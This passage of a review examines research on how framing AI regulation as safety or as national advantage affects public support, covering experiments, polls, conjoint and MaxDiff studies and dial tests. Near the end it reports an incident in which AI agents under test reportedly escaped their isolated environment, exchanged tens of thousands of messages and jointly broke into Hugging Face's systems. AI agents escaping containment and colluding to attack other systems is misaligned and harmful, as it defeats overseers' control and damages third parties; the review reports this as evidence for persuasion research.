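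This comparison spans two experiments that differed in subject, length and the rule in question, so it is weaker than a comparison within one experiment. The hopeful article also described a catastrophe, which the control group did not read about, so the higher support among the article's readers could come from the danger, the hope, or both. The comparison with the fearful article isolates the effect of hope better, but the difference there was not significant, with only about 300 readers for each article. Adding hope about remedies probably doesn't reduce support for regulation much, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it increases support.

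The hopeful article still used a risk frame, because it presented governance as credible protection from harm. Hope that a rule will work is different from the promise of an advantage, so the article's result does not directly support the claim that AI rules will attract investors.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments based on the gateway belief model, which holds that learning that scientists agree on something changes people's own beliefs, and that those beliefs then change what they support. Messages about scientific agreement raised support for "socially good" AI, partly through beliefs and partly through hope. The effect through hope was stronger when people thought scientists could work together effectively, and the effect through beliefs was stronger when they did not.

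This again concerns the valence of the technology, and wanting good AI is different from wanting rules for it. Someone could welcome AI that detects cancer and still oppose a stress test for credit models. The role of confidence in whoever has to do the work might carry over to governance. If it does, a hopeful message about a stress test will be more effective with readers who think the financial supervisor is competent, and readers who don't may respond better to a plain account of what experts agree on. This is an inference that an experiment on governance could easily contradict.

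### Which threat to describe

A common objection to warnings about extinction is that they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first (3,000 Americans) took place in February 2024, the second (1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain) in May, and the third (4,800 Americans) in June.

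Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and introductions from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June.

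Reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In February, people who had read about it also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In May, those who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only result that fits the distraction theory. After a correction for the number of tests, that result just missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

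These results make it unlikely that a few headlines about extinction stop people from worrying about bias. They are weaker evidence about distraction in politics, because a respondent can rate both risks highly, while a legislature has limited time and may not get to a second bill. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some respondents to rank the risks, which is closer to the choice a legislature faces, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

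A side result may be more useful for communicating systemic risk. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and that immediate harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. A credit model refusing good borrowers is more like the immediate harms they already find plausible, so an advocate may not have to overcome much disbelief. However, the experiments did not test harms that arise from interaction among systems, and their published results cover how people judge risks, not whether they want rules.

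How concretely a message describes the victims may matter as much as which harm it describes. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia stated their concern before and after reading a story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and stories with identifiable individual victims raised it more than stories with statistics. Some of the rise may reflect people guessing what the researchers hoped to see when they were asked the same question again, but that would not explain the difference between the stories. The paper's suggested explanation for this difference is that individual victims make a story more vivid.

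The result fits the prediction that a message should follow one borrower from refusal to refusal, but it concerns how worried people are, while the prediction was about what they do. A story about one borrower could also leave readers thinking that a single lender had made a mistake, which is the misunderstanding that a message about systemic risk has to prevent. The story would need to show the second and third lenders using the same model.

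### After the questionnaire

In most of these experiments, people read one text once and answered within minutes. Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their respondents about two months later and found no remaining difference in demand for intervention between groups that had read different statements. They note that priming effects tend to be short-lived, and that Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened between the two surveys.

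The follow-up could have missed a small lasting effect. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 750 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them was about 5 points. The pessimistic statement's original 6.7-point effect would probably have shown up if it had lasted in full, but an effect half that size might not have. Any lasting effect of a single statement still seems to be much smaller than its immediate effect, so a campaign that relies on one would have to reach people shortly before they vote or write to a legislator.

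Respondents in the experiments also gave the messages far more attention than people give a leaflet or a speech. Battiston and colleagues did not let respondents continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement. Excluding those who had made several mistakes roughly doubled the effects. Most voters who come across a politician's statement on AI will read it less carefully than even those respondents did, so the effect outside a survey is likely to be smaller.

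Most respondents also did not hear from anyone who disagreed. The balanced statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, which contained both the hopeful and the worrying predictions, gives a rough idea of what happens when they do. If the two had carried equal weight, demand for intervention should have changed by about 2 points, halfway between the effects of the optimistic and pessimistic statements. It rose by 4. The worrying predictions may have counted for more, although the difference is within the margin of error. The statement also presented a politician calmly weighing both sides, which is a gentler test than an opponent attacking the proposal.

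Stating an opinion also takes little effort. About 43% of Battiston and colleagues' respondents said they would sign a petition on AI, but only around 3% did so when the survey offered a link. The pessimistic statement, which raised demand for intervention the most, had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by 3.0 and 3.5 points.

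### One rule under two frames

None of these experiments presents the same rule to some people as a source of advantage and to others as protection from harm, so they can't establish which frame wins more support. They mostly show what happens when people think better or worse of AI. An advocate deciding whether to promise investment or safety has to extrapolate from those results.

In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a study designed to show 1,500 people one of three videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make them more productive, and the control video explains an unrelated theorem in economics. The outcomes include support for regulating AI. The control video is an improvement on giving the control group nothing to read, because its viewers also sit through a lesson and so lose patience at about the same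 rate as the others. But the videos vary what people believe about technology and give them no new reason to think better or worse of regulation itself. The registration contains no results.

A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could describe the stress test for shared lending models in identical words, then give half the participants the advantage frame and the other half the risk frame. If support is around 60% and the true difference between the frames is 4 points, they would need about 2,350 people per frame, or 4,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is well under half of Battiston and colleagues' sample. Testing whether an opponent's reply reduces support more under one frame than the other would take about four times as many people, or nearly 19,000, if that difference were also 4 points.

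## Polls and choice experiments that set safety against innovation and national advantage

Polls and choice experiments offer another way to compare the advantage frame with the risk frame, by asking people to choose between the benefits associated with each. They often set safety from AI against innovation or a lead over China, and people usually prefer safety. The margin varies widely, partly because the options differ in more than their framing.

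### A choice between two proposals

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between policies whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature counts. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. One pair looked like this:

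| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Its developers would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would apply at the | national level | international level |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 might want safety, trust governments more than firms, or dislike international rules, and researchers can't tell which from a single answer. Another respondent might see safety paired with technology firms, or innovation paired with government. These combinations balance out over about 128,000 pairs, so researchers can compare how often people chose safety proposals with how often they chose innovation proposals, and attribute the difference to the proposals' purpose.

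Respondents chose the safety proposals about 56% of the time and the innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12.5 points. The other features had much smaller effects. People preferred government authorities to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, by about 3 points each.

The 12.5-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In the remaining pairs, people chose safety over innovation by an estimated 61% to 39%. When people rated each proposal separately, safety added only 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and even the less popular options scored above the midpoint.

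This experiment comes closer to testing framing than experiments that praise or criticise AI, because it varies the stated purpose of regulation. But respondents had to imagine the rules themselves, and they may have pictured a subsidy when the purpose was innovation and a test or a ban when it was safety. Innovation is also vaguer than competitive advantage. No respondent read that a rule would bring their country investment, so the result is only indirect evidence against the advantage frame.

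The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was too small to rule out chance. The preference was similar in all three areas of use, ranging from 12 points in policing to 14 in warfare.

Preferences about who should make the rules varied more. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US favoured government, Brazilians slightly favoured technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For the workplace, respondents as a whole favoured neither government nor firms. Respondents in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare.

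In an exploratory analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. Safety counted for 8.5 points less among the first group, while government authority counted for 8.6 points more. Well-paid professionals are only a rough stand-in for executives, but advocates addressing executives or lawmakers shouldn't assume that a message that suits the public will suit them equally well.

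### Eight wordings in one poll

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports much larger majorities from a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters recruited through opt-in web panels. The institute calls its research independent, but it also campaigns for regulation. Its *New Polling* (2026) promoted an earlier survey by claiming that voters "want lawmakers to act".

The June poll asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. The table summarises the wordings published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

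| What the question offered | Argument against oversight | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards, with guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control, or no regulation | None | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| A focus on safety review or on "AI opportunity" | Helping American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% |
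| Formal review, "similar to how new drugs are reviewed", or light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower American innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | None | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process that White House officials are considering | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% |
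| Government testing for national security risks | Too much influence over private companies, slower American AI development | 59% | 23% |

The question in the bottom row differs from the others in its policy as well as its argument, so the result does not establish that national security is the weakest argument for oversight. In that question, government experts test models in cooperation with companies, and no requirement is mentioned, while the bill in the second row makes companies run tests. The alternative in the top row is easier to beat, because it is no regulation at all and is presented without an argument in its favour.

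Other questions in the poll suggest that security arguments can win support. Seventy percent of respondents supported cybersecurity requirements to stop foreign governments from obtaining American AI technology. Even the bill in the second row was presented with the argument that it would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe systems.

Support may also depend on who carries out the testing. Among Democrats, 72% supported the bill but 56% supported national security testing, while among Republicans the figures were 72% and 65%. The gap may be larger among Democrats because many do not want an administration they oppose to examine AI models, but the poll did not test that explanation. With roughly 350 people in each party, the difference between the parties' gaps could also be partly chance.

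Support for an identically worded proposal can change with the alternative offered. 57% wanted to keep new data centres out of their community when the only other choice was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative included guardrails.

The AI Policy Institute says it used split samples for some of its wordings, showing different versions to different people, but the published results give no separate sample sizes for these eight questions. If the same people answered all eight, earlier questions could have influenced later answers.

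### An independent check

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a simpler question, with no arguments for or against: whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of the 1,330 American adults surveyed in February and March answered "too little", while 8% answered "too much". In a second survey in June and July, published in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% answered "too little", a rise small enough to be due to chance.

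About two-thirds of Americans therefore wanted more regulation before anyone gave them a reason for it. This makes the institute's majorities believable, but its arguments may have added little support. The fact that 71% backed a bill after being told that its supporters say it would prevent large-scale harm doesn't show that the argument persuaded anyone. To find out, a pollster would have to ask some people about the same bill without the argument.

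The Annenberg results do not support the institute's claim that party differences are "negligible". In the spring, 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. The question may exaggerate the difference, because it asks people to judge a government run by a Republican president. But in practice a voter's opinion of an AI rule is likely to depend partly on who proposes it. (The centre's figures for independents are unreliable, since its press release gives 72% and its full results give 61%.)

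People who see AI as harmful are more likely to support regulation, but many who see it favorably support it too. Among Americans who thought AI's impact would be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little. Among those who thought it would be very positive, 43% said so, and 53% were content with the current amount. Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar pattern in their seven countries. People who saw AI mainly as a risk were the most supportive of regulation, but those who saw it mainly as an opportunity were slightly more supportive than people in the middle.

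### Advantage over another country

Only a few of these questions mention national advantage, and they do not all link it to the same position. The institute's question about "AI opportunity" linked staying ahead of foreign competitors to fewer rules, and only 19% chose that option. In another question, which linked advantage to restriction, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", while 17% preferred to give developers the freedom to innovate. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports a similar result from a poll a week later, in which two-thirds prioritized keeping AI from adversaries and 21% prioritized innovation.

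The 71% is the most encouraging figure here for an advantage frame, because it shows that voters will accept restrictions that come with a promise of national strength. But the option also promised protection from enemies, so the answers don't show which part people liked.

Few Americans seem to expect AI to give their country an edge. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 5% expected AI to have a positive impact on "U.S. competition with China", 43% expected a negative one and 30% were not sure. Some who chose the negative answer may have meant that competition itself is bad. Even so, an advocate who promises a lead over China can't assume the audience already expects one.

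*UK Compass* (Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, 2026) tested appeals to national rivalry more carefully. The polling firm YouGov surveyed UK adults in December 2025, with an effective sample of 2,774. The survey randomly divided them into three groups and asked how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI capabilities. One group read only that question, another read it with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and a third read it with "before China does" added.

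Among people who read only the question, 53% called it extremely or very important, compared with 63% of those who read about the United States and 55% of those who read about China. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 7 points, based on the margin Diffusion reports for the full sample. Mentioning the United States therefore probably raised support, while mentioning China may have had no effect. The race with China is a common argument in government policy, but it was less effective with this audience than the prospect of dependence on an ally.

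The two versions name different countries and make different appeals. "Before China does" appeals to winning, while "rather than relying" appeals to protection from dependence. Feelings about the countries could therefore explain the result as well as framing does. Both versions are also about building AI, not governing it.

Diffusion goes further and says that mentioning the wrong competitor to the wrong audience "backfires". Its evidence includes an 8-point fall among 2024 Green voters who read about China. The Greens had only 6% of the vote, which leaves about 55 of their voters per group, so an 8-point difference could easily be chance.

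### Six groups and a common opponent

*UK Compass* also sorts the British public into six groups by their attitudes to AI.

| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 81% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 83% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 82% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 44% |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 52% |
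| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 31% |

Diffusion says that these groups predict opinions on AI policy better than any single demographic trait does. This is partly because Diffusion formed the groups from people's concern, excitement and trust regarding AI. The groups still show that experience with AI doesn't determine what people think of it. More than 80% of Pragmatic Sceptics and of Market Optimists have used AI tools, but the Sceptics are three times as likely to be concerned.

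Hopeful Regulators are the most promising audience for a message that favours both AI and rules. They are almost evenly split between excitement and concern, and 38% of them trust the government to control AI, compared with 3% of Alarmed Populists. Nationally, 85% of people want stronger laws to make AI safe, but only 18% have any trust in the government's ability to control it. Most people therefore want laws from a government they don't trust to control AI, which matches the problem of low efficacy described in research on fear appeals. A message to these people has to explain why the proposed rule would work.

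The survey also asked people to choose between pairs of statements about AI policy, and most chose protection over competitiveness. When the argument for letting AI companies use copyrighted work was that it kept the UK competitive, 17% agreed and 70% wanted restrictions. When the argument for sharing anonymised health records was better treatment, 41% agreed and 48% were opposed. The issues differ, so the comparison is rough, but people seem much more willing to trade protection for a specific benefit to patients than for competitiveness. An advocate who uses an advantage frame might do better to say who would gain and how.

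A separate question, which produced the survey's most widely applicable campaign advice, asked whether people would rather "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or support business and engineers to drive growth. Overall, 64% chose to rein in billionaires and 27% chose growth. Reining in billionaires was the majority choice among people who intended to vote Green (90%) and those who intended to vote for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party (55%). Conservatives were about evenly split.

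Diffusion recommends presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in "billionaire tech power", and says this is the only frame it tested that appeals to both Green and Reform voters. The quoted options show that many voters in both parties dislike the power of billionaires, but they do not mention AI or any rule for it. A Reform voter who dislikes that power may still oppose an AI regulator.

Diffusion also ran a dial test, in which respondents rated how persuasive they found five policy messages from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 100. The best-scoring messages named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Messages that offered a positive vision without saying who would deliver it or how did well at first, but they lost their appeal on reflection and divided respondents by party.

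This fits the evidence that warnings work better with a credible remedy, and it suggests that hopeful messages also need a plan. But the five messages were about different policies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of their structure. A listener can also find a message persuasive without changing their mind.

### Why strong support can go with little attention

In the same British survey, only a low single-digit percentage of respondents named AI among the issues that mattered most to them. The cost of living came first with 29%, followed by immigration with 23%. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a starker contrast from a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June: 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed it as one of their top two issues.

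According to Jain, 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two priorities. That is nearly all of the 27% who thought extinction likely, so only around 7% of that group put AI in their top two. Allowing for rounding, they were hardly more likely to do so than voters in general. Believing that AI poses an enormous threat apparently does little by itself to make it a priority for voters.

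High support and low salience can coexist because people can tell a pollster they support a policy without giving anything up, whereas ranking issues requires them to weigh AI against everything else they care about. The difference matters to a legislator who wants to be re-elected. Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 700 favour the stress test and 130 oppose it. If 6% of the supporters care enough to base their vote on it, the legislator gains 42 votes by backing it. If 40% of the opponents do, perhaps because they work for the lenders, the legislator loses 52. Backing the test would then lose the legislator a net 10 votes, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than five to one.

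In Britain, the side that wants AI rules may be the more politically active one. *UK Compass* found that, in the past year, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition, while 45% of Market Optimists had taken no political action. But the petitions could have been about anything, so these figures don't show that the signers would sign one about AI.

A frame has an effect only if fewer people would agree with the proposal without it, so 70% agreement with a framed proposal does not by itself show that the frame works. When two-thirds of people already want more regulation, not many are left to persuade. A campaign would learn more by testing whether a message moves AI up people's list of priorities or gets them to contact a legislator.

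Opinion sometimes moves quickly on things people can picture near their homes. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while demand for regulation barely changed. Diffusion suggests connecting AI to worries people already have, with lines such as "AI is why your insurance premium went up". It labels this advice as interpretation, not as a finding. For the lending case, the equivalent would be telling people that one shared model may be why every bank turned them down.

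## Tests of which risks move people to act

Most people tell pollsters they want AI regulated, so campaigners have begun to ask which harms would move people to sign a petition or write to a representative. An American study and a British one ranked AI harms by how much they motivate people, and a set of American focus groups tested whole scripts. This research is most useful to advocates who have already chosen a risk frame and need to decide which risk to describe. It provides almost no evidence on whether an advantage frame would work better.

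### Picking the best and worst message

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The team ranked the messages using a method called MaxDiff. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly drawn messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

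Across all respondents, the survey displayed messages 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 times, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks, then divide by its appearances. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times would score 500 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.14. Scores can range from −1, for a message picked as worst every time it appeared, to 1, for one picked as best every time.

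The method is useful because people have to choose between messages. If they rated each one out of five, many would give nearly everything a four. But the scores are only relative. Every set produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 scores average about zero however good or bad the messages are, and one message would come first even if none of them would get anyone to write a letter.

Messaging about jobs scored highest, and messaging about children also did well. The three messages about children had similar scores, so the theme seems to work regardless of wording. Messaging about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst, and existential risk had the lowest score overall.

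Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it came last "across all demographics". If the sample's age mix matched that of the adult population, it included only about 125 people in that age group, so the higher ranking could be due to chance. Still, this evidence is too weak to rule out existential risk as a message for a campaign aimed at students.

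People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health, and those over 65 were the most responsive to jobs and children. Even people without children ranked the children theme second.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could lower its score considerably. This happened to mental health, which would have scored about zero without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Existential risk might also have done better with other wording, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the way a message presented it. Within the jobs and children themes, messages that stated a risk did better than those that told a story or appealed to consensus.

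The bigger limitation is that people had to predict their own behaviour. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, most of those who said they would sign a petition on AI didn't sign one when they got the chance. A respondent may pick a message about jobs because it seems true or important, without intending to contact anyone.

Jobs were the highest-scoring theme in the survey, but participants in the team's own focus groups tended to treat the threat to jobs as a private matter. They cared a great deal about it but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

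Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. People who worry about AI catastrophe had little reason to want existential risk to come last, so their interests don't explain the ranking. But the paper argues for campaigning on everyday harms, which may have made it easier to overlook the exceptions in the abstract.

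### Whom to approach first

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend two audiences from a separate Seismic survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In June 2025, respondents placed themselves between pairs of opposing statements on 15 questions about AI and the wider world. A statistical model then grouped people with similar answers into 20 segments. Seismic singled out five segments whose members tended to take civic action and either worried about AI or had jobs exposed to it.

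One of the two recommended segments is the Tech-Positive Urbanites, about 20.2 million people across the five countries. They are highly educated, and most have mid-level office jobs, often in technical roles. They use AI a lot and are more willing than most people to let it manage their money. But they are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job, and they take part in protests much more often.

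The other segment, the World Guardians, has about 31.2 million people. They tend to be richer, slightly older and socially progressive, and they worry more about society and future generations than about their own jobs. Sixty percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI, more than in any other segment. They vote and sign petitions at high rates.

Trippenbach and colleagues infer that these segments are the easiest to mobilise from their members' beliefs and existing political activity. The reported MaxDiff results cover groups such as women, parents and Trump voters, but not the segments. People who sign many petitions may sign one about AI whatever the message, so the choice of harm may matter less for them than for everyone else. A campaign that needs signatures quickly should still start with these people, but finding out which message works on them would require testing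 it with them.

### What people did after reading

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. They read about harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. The lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only flattering results. The scores below, on an index from 0 to 100, come from a technology founder's post on the forum LessWrong, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The table also shows how the nearest theme did in the American test.

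| Harm | British trial | American MaxDiff test |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 | Not included |
| Jobs | 58 | Highest of six themes |
| Relationships | 38 | Children, a related theme, did well |
| Extinction | 14 | Lowest of six themes |

The post doesn't explain how the lab calculated the index. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the strongest harm at 100 and measured the others against it. If so, reading about extinction had about a seventh of the effect of reading about environmental harm, but the index doesn't show how large either effect was. If the environmental text raised willingness to act by a full point on a ten-point scale, the extinction text raised it by 0.14 points, and the choice of harm matters a lot. If the environmental text raised it by only 0.1 points, the index would be the same, but neither text did much. The index could also be an average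 of several measures, in which case the ratio would have no simple meaning.

In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors, the lab planned to record people's intentions and also "tangible actions" such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. It planned for eight groups of readers, but the trial covered eleven harms. If each person read about one harm and the groups were equal in size, each group had around 315 people.

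By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with about 3% in Battiston and colleagues' survey. The rate may have been higher because the petition was easier to reach or because participants had just read about a harm. The total doesn't show which harm produced the signatures, or how many people would have signed without reading anything. With about 315 people per group, the margin of error on the difference in signing between two groups would be around 7 percentage points, so the trial could detect a large difference between two harms but couldn't reliably rank harms with similar effects.

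Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act if they thought the harm was happening now and if they were concerned for others, especially those they felt responsible for. The lab randomly assigned the harms but not the anger, so people who were already inclined to act may have been angrier. Even so, the result is awkward for campaigns that rely on fear, because people usually need someone to blame before they get angry, and a warning that AI might kill everyone often doesn't identify anyone.

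Reading about AI in warfare reportedly raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. One possible reason is that people find war a believable way for extinction to happen. However, this result is about concern, and the trial's main lesson is that concern and action do not always go together.

According to the LessWrong post, real campaigns show the same pattern. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because signing takes a minute and marching can take a day. The petition also concerned a single project that local people had the power to stop. Extinction warnings usually lack that kind of efficacy, and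 this difference may explain the petition's success just as well as its subject does.

Social Change Lab's proposal promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately. Like Seismic, the lab therefore has a reason to find that some message works, but no obvious reason to favour messages about environmental harm over those about extinction.

### Why jobs did better in America

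Both studies found that jobs motivate people more than extinction does. But jobs came top in one study and scored only 58 in the other, so the studies appear to disagree about whether jobs are a strong subject or only stronger than extinction, which is a weak one.

Part of the answer is that the American test didn't include any messages about the environment. Jobs came first among the messages tested, but might have come second if Trippenbach and colleagues had added three about data centres and electricity bills.

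The studies also gave people different tasks. In the American test, people compared messages side by side and picked the one most likely to make them act. In the British trial, they read about harms and then had a chance to act. People might pick a message about job loss in a comparison because losing a job would be so serious, but not act when given the chance because they see retraining as their own responsibility. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues ran give reason to expect this.

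The country and the date may also affect the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and the cost of living made jobs more pressing for Americans. The British trial took place five months later, so other news could have influenced its results. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when the press was full of stories about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok producing fake nude images, so one scandal may be enough to change the ranking.

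The most useful of these explanations for a campaigner is that choosing a message differs from acting on it. Messages about jobs are good at getting people's attention, but they have to explain what politicians could do and why retraining isn't enough. Using both methods in the same country, with the same list of harms, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

Whether risks to children move people to act is less certain than either study suggests. The British trial tested harm to relationships in general, which scored 38, and did not single out children. The LessWrong post predicts that a message about children and AI companions would do much better, citing Seismic's survey, in which 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. This is plausible, but it assumes that worry leads to action, and that assumption failed for jobs.

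### Whether concern about losing control has fallen

The LessWrong post also claims, citing the Seismic Foundation, that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same foundation but say that concern has held steady at around 60%.

The steady figure is more credible. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a single round of Seismic fieldwork, in June 2025, which can't show a change over two years. The 67% must come from another survey, which may have asked different people a different question. Two of the paper's authors work for Seismic. If Seismic's data had shown concern falling by almost half, they would have had a strong reason to report it, because it would have strengthened their case that extinction warnings don't work.

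The 36% could still be a real result for a narrower question. If 36% of people are "very concerned" and another 24% are "somewhat concerned", one writer could report 36% and another 60%, and both would be right. But anyone who compared that 36% with an earlier figure for both answers together would wrongly conclude that concern had fallen sharply.

Campaigners therefore shouldn't cite the fall as evidence that extinction warnings have backfired. A steady 60% doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect either, since concern might have dropped without them.

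### The break-in at Hugging Face

Dial tests record people's reactions moment by moment, so they can show how people react to a whole argument, which a ranking of single messages can't. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds that the research firm held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

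Engagious recommends a script that begins with problems people already recognise, such as job losses, data centres and harm to children. It then turns to emerging problems and possible catastrophes, and ends with specific rules, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

In July, Engagious made the case for worrying about catastrophe by using warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, more details came out about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had never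 heard of it, and many were horrified. Talk of future dangers no longer struck them as scaremongering.

The new story may well have caused the change, but that can't be established from two rounds with different scripts. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly because users didn't think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The new script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Either change could have made people more receptive. The groups may also have differed by chance, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. A proper test would keep the rest of the script the same and randomly assign people to hear either the leaders' warnings or the break-in.

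It is also unclear how much the story would help win support for rules. In July, participants backed the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The break-in made catastrophe more believable, but these participants may not have needed to believe in it to want AI companies to report incidents. The story might do more to make people see the issue as important, or to build support for rules that make sense only if catastrophe is possible, but Engagious reports nothing on either.

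People's remaining doubts were mostly about whether the rules would work. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. A campaign that uses the Hugging Face story would still need to answer these objections.

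Engagious also tested an opposition script, which promised that AI would transform health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of these claims. This is a little discouraging for anyone who wants to promise large benefits from governance, but the script promised benefits from AI itself. It may also have been easier to reject than a real opposition script, because Engagious was looking for a narrative in favour of safety rules, while the industry's advertisers would be trying to defeat that narrative.

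The published summary leaves out the part of the incident that is most interesting for systemic risk. Engagious describes a "model" escaping and hacking others, which makes it sound as if one machine failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents all belonged to one company, so this was not a failure spread across many institutions. But the harm did come from many AI systems acting together, and campaigners could describe it that way. Nobody has reported whether audiences find that version as frightening as the one about a single escaped model, or as easy to follow.

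### Victims with names

If the Hugging Face story worked, it did so by describing an event instead of a prediction. A story about a person can also make a danger concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* found that identifiable victims raised concern more than statistics did. The stories in that experiment covered biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons.

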